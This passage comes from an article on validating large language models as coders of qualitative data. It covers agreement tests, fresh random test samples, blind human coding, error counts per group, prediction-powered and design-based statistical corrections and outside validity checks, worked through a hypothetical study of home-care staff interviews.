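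Researchers have started to use these tests in applied work. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) had 15 models score 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine on 103 criteria. The best setup for each criterion kept or raised the human raters' agreement on 91 criteria and passed the alternative annotator test on 90. But they chose each setup from 523 prompt configurations, so luck may account for some of the passes here too. They conclude that models can help score such answers, but that researchers still need to check the results against human ratings.

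### What passing leaves open

A model that passes ALTRA-TEST can replace one of three human labels without much loss of agreement. Most researchers want the model to code the rest of the material alone, with nobody to correct its recurring errors.

In the example where the model wrongly applied *unpredictable hours* to 18 night-staff segments, the three people would have an average alpha of about 0.66. Replacing one of their labels with the model's would raise it slightly, to about 0.67, and with enough segments the model would be almost certain to pass. If it then joined two of the people in a majority vote, they would outvote most of its mistakes, leaving only about 3 of the 18. If it coded alone, all 18 would remain, along with the false difference between day and night staff.

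None of the tests can detect a mistake that the model shares with the human coders. Omar and colleagues simulated a wrong label that both people and the model tended to choose when they made a mistake. The test could still identify models that made fewer errors than people, but a model that passed would repeat the shared mistakes. Better models passed 100% of the time when they shared this bias and 91% of the time when only the people had it, so the test penalised them for avoiding a human mistake.

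Minority readings can also disappear. Calderon and colleagues prove that a coder who always gives the majority's code will do at least as well as every held-out person on every segment, so the ideal coder under their test never gives a minority reading. They suggest giving more weight to particular coders or labels when minority views matter, as in judging whether a remark is offensive. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of coders who read the texts differently. Models that followed the larger group usually passed, but models that followed a much smaller group rarely did, even when they made fewer errors than the people.

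Running ALTRA-TEST separately for each group of coders can reveal this problem. In a dataset where 123 people judged the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the test drew labels from everyone. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, and only one model passed in all of them. The other three failed among the Latinx raters, and one of them also failed in two more groups. The failures were narrow, and with 13 tests per model, some could be due to chance. The test also needs at least three labels per segment from each group, which few interview studies could provide.

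## What checks can validate a language model as a coder?

A researcher who wants a model to code alone needs to know how often it is wrong, in which direction and for which participants. Human coders can measure these errors by labeling a well-chosen sample, and the researcher can then use their labels to correct the study's results. Suppose the home-care study has grown to 40,000 segments, half from day staff and half from night staff, and an LLM coder will label them all.

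### Fix the codebook and prompt first

Human coders first code a development set of perhaps 100 segments. The researcher then revises the codebook and prompt until most of the model's remaining mistakes on this set are borderline cases. Pimentel and Meyer (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment*, did this for a code from the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in ten inkblots. The code, *morbid content*, applies when someone sees something damaged or sad, such as a butterfly with a broken wing. With an early prompt, the model applied it to any fire or explosion, so Pimentel and Meyer added a rule that an object must be damaged. The code is uncommon, so their development set contained 30 responses with it and 30 without.

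High agreement on the development set is weak evidence, because the researcher wrote the prompt to fit those segments. Fang and colleagues advise deciding in advance how much agreement the study needs, so that the researcher also knows when to stop revising the prompt. Baumann and colleagues advise reporting every model and prompt tried. After this stage, the prompt, model version and settings stay fixed. A researcher who changes them after seeing the test results needs a new test sample.

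### Draw a fresh random sample

The test segments should come at random from the material the study will analyse, because a test set chosen to contain many examples of the codes can hide how often the model applies them wrongly. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o look for six codes in emails evaluating open-source software projects. On a test set of 120 emails chosen this way, F1 ranged from 0.74 to 1.00. They then ran the model on 3,149 emails and checked 60 of its applications of each code. For the best code, 8% were wrong, and for the worst, about the involvement of project mentors, 53% were.

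Lower prevalence alone can cause much of such a drop. When a code is rarer, a larger share of the model's applications of it are wrong, even if the model is no worse at coding.

Fang and colleagues advise sampling from each group that the study will compare, so the researcher draws 200 segments from day staff and 200 from night staff. This sample is large enough for a common code but not for a rare one. If *reluctance to ask* applies to 5% of segments, 400 segments will contain about 20 instances. The researcher can find more by adding segments that the model has already coded yes, provided the probability of choosing each segment is known.

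Say the model applied *reluctance to ask* to 2,000 of the 40,000 segments. The researcher checks 100 of these and 200 of the other 38,000. Each checked segment represents 20 segments in the first case and 190 in the second:

| | Segments checked | Human applied the code | Estimated instances in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model applied the code | 100 of 2,000 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Model did not apply it | 200 of 38,000 | 4 | 760 |

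In the raw sample, the model found 60 of the 64 instances, or 94%. Weighting changes this to 1,200 of about 1,960, or 61%, and lowers kappa from 0.64 to 0.59. The estimate of 760 misses is rough because it depends on four segments, and the true number could be anywhere from about 200 to 1,900. Narrowing that range would require reading many more segments that the model left uncoded, nearly all of which will lack the code.

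### Keep the model's labels hidden

Asking people to correct a model's labels, instead of labelling the data independently, can raise the model's score without saving time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers label quotations from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 and some saw none. Those who saw suggestions were no faster, but they were more confident, and they followed the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of themes significantly. The models scored significantly higher against these workers' labels than against independent labels.

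The human coders should work without seeing the model's output. They also shouldn't know which segments the researcher added to the sample because the model coded them yes, so the researcher should shuffle those segments in with the rest. If two people code the sample independently before settling their differences, readers can see how well people agree on the same material.

### Count misses and false applications in each group

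For each code, the study should report how many instances the model found, how many it missed and how many times it applied the code wrongly. It should do so separately for the groups it compares. For *unpredictable hours*, the counts might be:

| | Day staff | Night staff |
|---|---|---|
| Both applied the code | 72 | 80 |
| Human only (misses) | 8 | 0 |
| Model only (false applications) | 8 | 36 |
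| Neither | 112 | 84 |
| Human's rate | 40% | 40% |
| Model's rate | 40% | 58% |
| Share of instances missed | 10% | 0% |
| Share of other segments wrongly coded | 7% | 30% |

Kappa for all 400 segments is 0.74, but the last row shows a problem that kappa doesn't detect. The model wrongly codes 30% of the night staff's other segments and only 7% of the day staff's. The 95% interval for this 23-point gap runs from 14 to 33 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

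Because a small sample can miss a serious gap, the researcher should check whether the largest gap within the interval would change the finding. A study with 40 codes and several groups will also show some gaps by chance, so it makes sense to name the important comparisons beforehand.

### Read the disagreements

Counts show that the model applies the night staff code too often, but not why. In the emails, Dunivin and colleagues found that the model misapplied codes in two ways. Sometimes it ignored the codebook, for example by applying the code for mentors' involvement when a writer only mentioned being a mentor. At other times it coded a criterion as present when the writer was debating whether that criterion should matter rather than using it to judge a project.

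The second kind showed that the human codebook had not clearly separated the two uses. The researchers tightened the rule and corrected some of their own labels. Some of the model's "errors" were therefore acceptable under the earlier rule, but most of those for the mentors code were not, because the model had usually not followed the definition.

They then had GPT-4o reread every segment it had coded yes, along with its original reason and a description of the known mistakes, and confirm or withdraw the code. Estimated kappa rose from 0.53 to 0.78 for the mentors code, and from 0.50 to 0.68 for a code about technical and market significance. A second pass like this can't recover instances the model missed, since it covers only the segments coded yes. The person who judged the 60 applications per code had also read the model's reasons, which the researchers acknowledge could have influenced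 those judgements.

Xu and colleagues offer a more formal way to decide whether a prompt is worth improving. Two people who did not help create the reference coding label the same sample from the same instructions as the model. On a rating scale, the researcher separates errors of one step from larger ones, which are more likely to reflect a misunderstanding of the concept. The method then divides each type of error between the task and the model:

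errors due to the task = model's error rate × human error rate / (human error rate + model's error rate)

If the model is one step off on 20% of segments and people are one step off on 10%, the formula attributes 6.7 of the model's 20 percentage points to the task and 13.3 to the model. This split is a rough guide at best. If the model made as many errors as people, the formula would still attribute half of the model's errors to the model itself. The formula also uses only the totals, so the result is the same whether or not people and the model made errors on the same segments.

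### Correct the results with the human labels

Once people have coded a random sample, the researcher can do more than accept or reject the model. In 2023 two groups of statisticians and social scientists published closely related corrections, prediction-powered inference (PPI) and design-based supervised learning (DSL). Both combine the model's labels for the whole corpus with human labels for a sample. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the basic correction for a checked segment is:

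corrected label = model's label + (human's label − model's label) / probability of being checked

Unchecked segments keep the model's label. The researcher checked one night-staff segment in 100, so a false application gets a corrected label of 1 + (0 − 1)/0.01 = −99. That number is meaningless for the segment, but it corrects the total. The model coded 11,600 of the 20,000 night-staff segments yes, and the 36 false applications in the sample represent about 3,600 in the corpus. Subtracting them leaves 8,000, or 40%.

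For a simple random sample, a shorter calculation gives the same answer. The model's rate in the corpus is 58%, and in the 200 checked segments the human rate is 18 points lower than the model's, so the corrected rate is 58 − 18 = 40%.

A researcher could get 40% from the 200 human labels alone, but with a larger standard error of √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200), or about 3.5 points. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the uncertainty from the checked sample depends on how much the gap between human and model labels varies. That gap is −1 for 36 segments and 0 for 164, which gives a standard error of about 2.7 points. A researcher would need to hand-code about 325 segments to match that without the model.

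The correction helps by removing some of the chance error in the sample. Suppose the 200 segments happened to include too many complaints, so that human coders marked 43% as complaints and the model marked 61%. Hand coding alone would give an estimate of 43%, but the average gap would still be −18 points, so the corrected estimate would still be 40%.

Correcting each group separately gives this comparison:

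| Method | Day staff | Night staff | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's 40,000 labels | 40% | 58% | 18 points | 17 to 19 |
| 400 human labels | 40% | 40% | 0 points | −10 to 10 |
| Model's labels, corrected | 40% | 40% | 0 points | −7 to 7 |

Correcting each group separately matters because a single average correction would preserve the false difference between them. The average gap across all 400 checked segments is −9 points. Subtracting 9 from both groups would give 31% and 49%, which are still 18 points apart.

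For a regression, the researcher uses the corrected labels as the outcome instead of the LLM coder's. DSL first trains a small statistical model on the checked segments to predict the human label from the LLM coder's label and other information, such as the speaker's shift. It then corrects that prediction instead of the LLM coder's label. Here the small model would estimate that a yes for night staff is right only about 69% of the time, which would reduce the standard error to about 2.5 points.

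### What the correction assumes

The correction treats the human labels as the target. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, point out that it can't fix systematic errors in those labels. If the human coders mistake the night staff's jokes for complaints, the corrected results will contain the same mistake.

The researcher must also know each segment's probability of being checked, and that probability can't be zero. Checking only the first 200 segments, or only the interviews that looked most interesting, doesn't meet this condition. Checking only the segments on which several models disagree doesn't meet it either, and the sample would contain none of the errors the models share. Disputed segments can be checked more often if the others also have a known, nonzero chance of selection.

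The standard errors above assume independent segments, as does the simple interval for kappa. If the 200 segments came from ten night workers, the researcher should calculate the uncertainty from differences between workers instead.

Human labels need not be perfect if an expert reviews some of them. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, apply the correction twice, first using the expert's decisions to correct the ordinary human coders' labels, then using these corrected labels to correct the model's. In their tests, this reduced the error in the final estimates by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's decisions alone. Teams that send only disagreements to an expert can't use the method as it stands, because the expert must also review some segments on which the coders agreed. The method treats the expert's decisions as correct, so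 anything the expert consistently misses would remain uncorrected.

### Fewer false findings, more missed ones

The confidence interval for a corrected estimate accounts for the model's labeling errors, so it is wider than the one a researcher gets by treating the model's labels as correct. In the home-care study, the standard error of the corrected difference between groups is about 3.4 points. If night staff really complained 5 points more often, the study would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference.

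Baumann and colleagues tested this on the hypotheses described earlier. When there was no real effect, replacing some of the model's labels with human ones still led to a false finding in 30% to 38% of cases. A correction called confidence-driven inference, in which humans label more of the segments where the model is likely to be wrong, reduced this to about the expected 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But corrections missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than simple replacement did.

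More surprisingly, they found that researchers with 1,000 human labels did better on average if they discarded the model's labels. This is a serious warning for medium-sized studies, but it may not apply to very large ones. No dataset had more than about 10,000 texts, and the 1,000 labels could cover up to 70% of a dataset, leaving the model little to add.

Two other comparisons are more favourable. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) measured how far estimates were from those based on expert labels for every text, instead of counting wrong conclusions about significance. On average, both PPI and DSL came closer than the expert sample alone, and DSL usually came closest. On a dataset about misinformation, however, DSL did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size. The researchers couldn't explain this,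 and agreement between the model and the experts did not predict it. They didn't test samples of fewer than 200 expert labels because the corrections became unstable below that size.

Wang and Li tested three newer models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B) on three datasets. For hate speech and protest events, the basic PPI-style correction of yes/no labels gave larger errors than human labels alone with all three models, while the DSL-style correction gave smaller ones. The basic correction is inaccurate when a model makes many errors. If a model miscodes 30% of 200 checked segments, equally in both directions, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.5 for hand coding alone.

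Giving the model's labels less weight avoids this. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) sets the weight for an average as follows, where n is the number of segments with human labels and N the number without:

weight = N / (N + n) × covariance of human and model labels / variance of model labels

If a model's labels are unrelated to the human ones, the weight is near zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. For the night staff, the weight is about 0.68, and the standard error falls from 2.7 to 2.5 points. With adequate samples, the weighted estimate is always at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

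In Wang and Li's protest data, the model's uncorrected labels gave smaller errors than any correction, because the bias was smaller than the random variation that correcting it introduced. On the news data, Qwen's uncorrected probabilities gave larger errors than human labels alone. Researchers need human labels to tell which case applies, so it is safer to report the corrected estimate, with the uncorrected one beside it.

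### Keep the model's probabilities

Wang and Li also found a way to make corrections more precise that takes little extra effort. They asked each model for the probability of every code and kept all the probabilities, whereas most researchers keep only the most likely code. If a model gives 0.6 to a sentence that only mentions a rota and 0.95 to a clear complaint, there is a smaller gap to correct using the human labels.

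Using the probabilities reduced error by 3% to 21% with the PPI-style correction and by 1% to 4% with the DSL-style correction, for all three models on all three datasets. For the news and protest data, the DSL-style gain was equivalent to needing about 6% to 12% fewer human labels. The reduction in labels was smaller for hate speech, and close to zero for one model. Without human correction, the probabilities were better than ordinary labels in only five of nine comparisons, so they can't replace the human sample.

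### Do the codes relate to other measures as expected?

Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, argues that agreement with people makes a model a reliable coder but doesn't show that it measures the intended concept, because it may rely on something that tends to accompany that concept. In the home-care interviews, for example, a model might respond to the word "rota" rather than to complaints about hours. A researcher can test for this by writing pairs of sentences, such as a neutral remark about the rota and a complaint about hours that never mentions it, and seeing which ones the model codes.

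Another check compares the codes with evidence from outside the text. After fixing their prompt, Pimentel and Meyer had GPT-4.1 Mini code 2,176 Rorschach responses from 84 patients three times. Kappa with the human assessors was 0.72 to 0.74, below the 0.81 that an earlier study found for students and the 0.90 for experienced coders. But psychologists interpret each patient's total, and the model's totals agreed very closely with the assessors', with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical scores) of 0.94 to 0.95.

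They then compared the totals with five questionnaire scales on which the same patients had reported depression, anxiety and similar problems. The average correlation with these scales was 0.61 for the human assessors' totals and 0.66 for the model's. Rejecting the model for a kappa below 0.80 would have meant rejecting a coder whose totals correlated with the patients' own reports at least as strongly as the human assessors' did.

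The slightly higher correlation doesn't prove that the model coded better. It applied *morbid content* a little more often than the assessors, 10.2 times per 100 responses compared with 9.3. If the extra codes went to patients who spoke gloomily without describing anything damaged or sad, they would raise the correlation with depression while breaking the coding rules. The 84 patients were also a favourable group for this comparison. Pimentel and Meyer chose people who had approached both tests in a similar way, because earlier work had found strong correlations in such people.

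In the home-care study, the outside evidence could be payroll records. Workers whose interviews contain many complaints about unpredictable hours should, on average, have had more late changes to their shifts. If the coding shows far more complaints among night staff than day staff, but night staff had no more late changes, the researcher has reason to reread the night staff's interviews. This check can expose a mistake that the model and the human coders share, which comparing their codes could not. A mismatch doesn't prove the coding is wrong, since night staff may mind late changes more.

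### When the study is small

Statistical correction makes little sense for a study of 12 interviews and 300 segments. It would need at least 200 human labels to be stable, and coding the other 100 by hand would take less time than setting up the correction. Fang and colleagues note that manual coding can be cheaper and more efficient for small projects.

The model can still serve as a second reader. The researcher codes all the data first, so that the model's codes don't influence their own, then has the model code the same segments and reviews every disagreement. This use doesn't require knowing the model's error rate, because a person decides each case.

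Inductive coding has no reference to compare a model's codes with. *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis* (2024) merges codes separately developed by people and models into one list, then measures each coder's contribution to it. The measures include how much of the list a coder covered, how far its codes overlapped with the others' and how many were new. A high novelty score may mean that a model noticed something everyone else missed or that it invented a theme, so somebody has to check the codes against the passages.

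Some material is a poor fit for an LLM coder at any scale. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* advises against using one where experts disagree for substantive reasons, where the coding requires cultural understanding that the model lacks, or where the label will be used to decide something important about an individual. If two experienced researchers read "you don't like to keep asking" differently because they understand care work differently, the study should discuss both readings.
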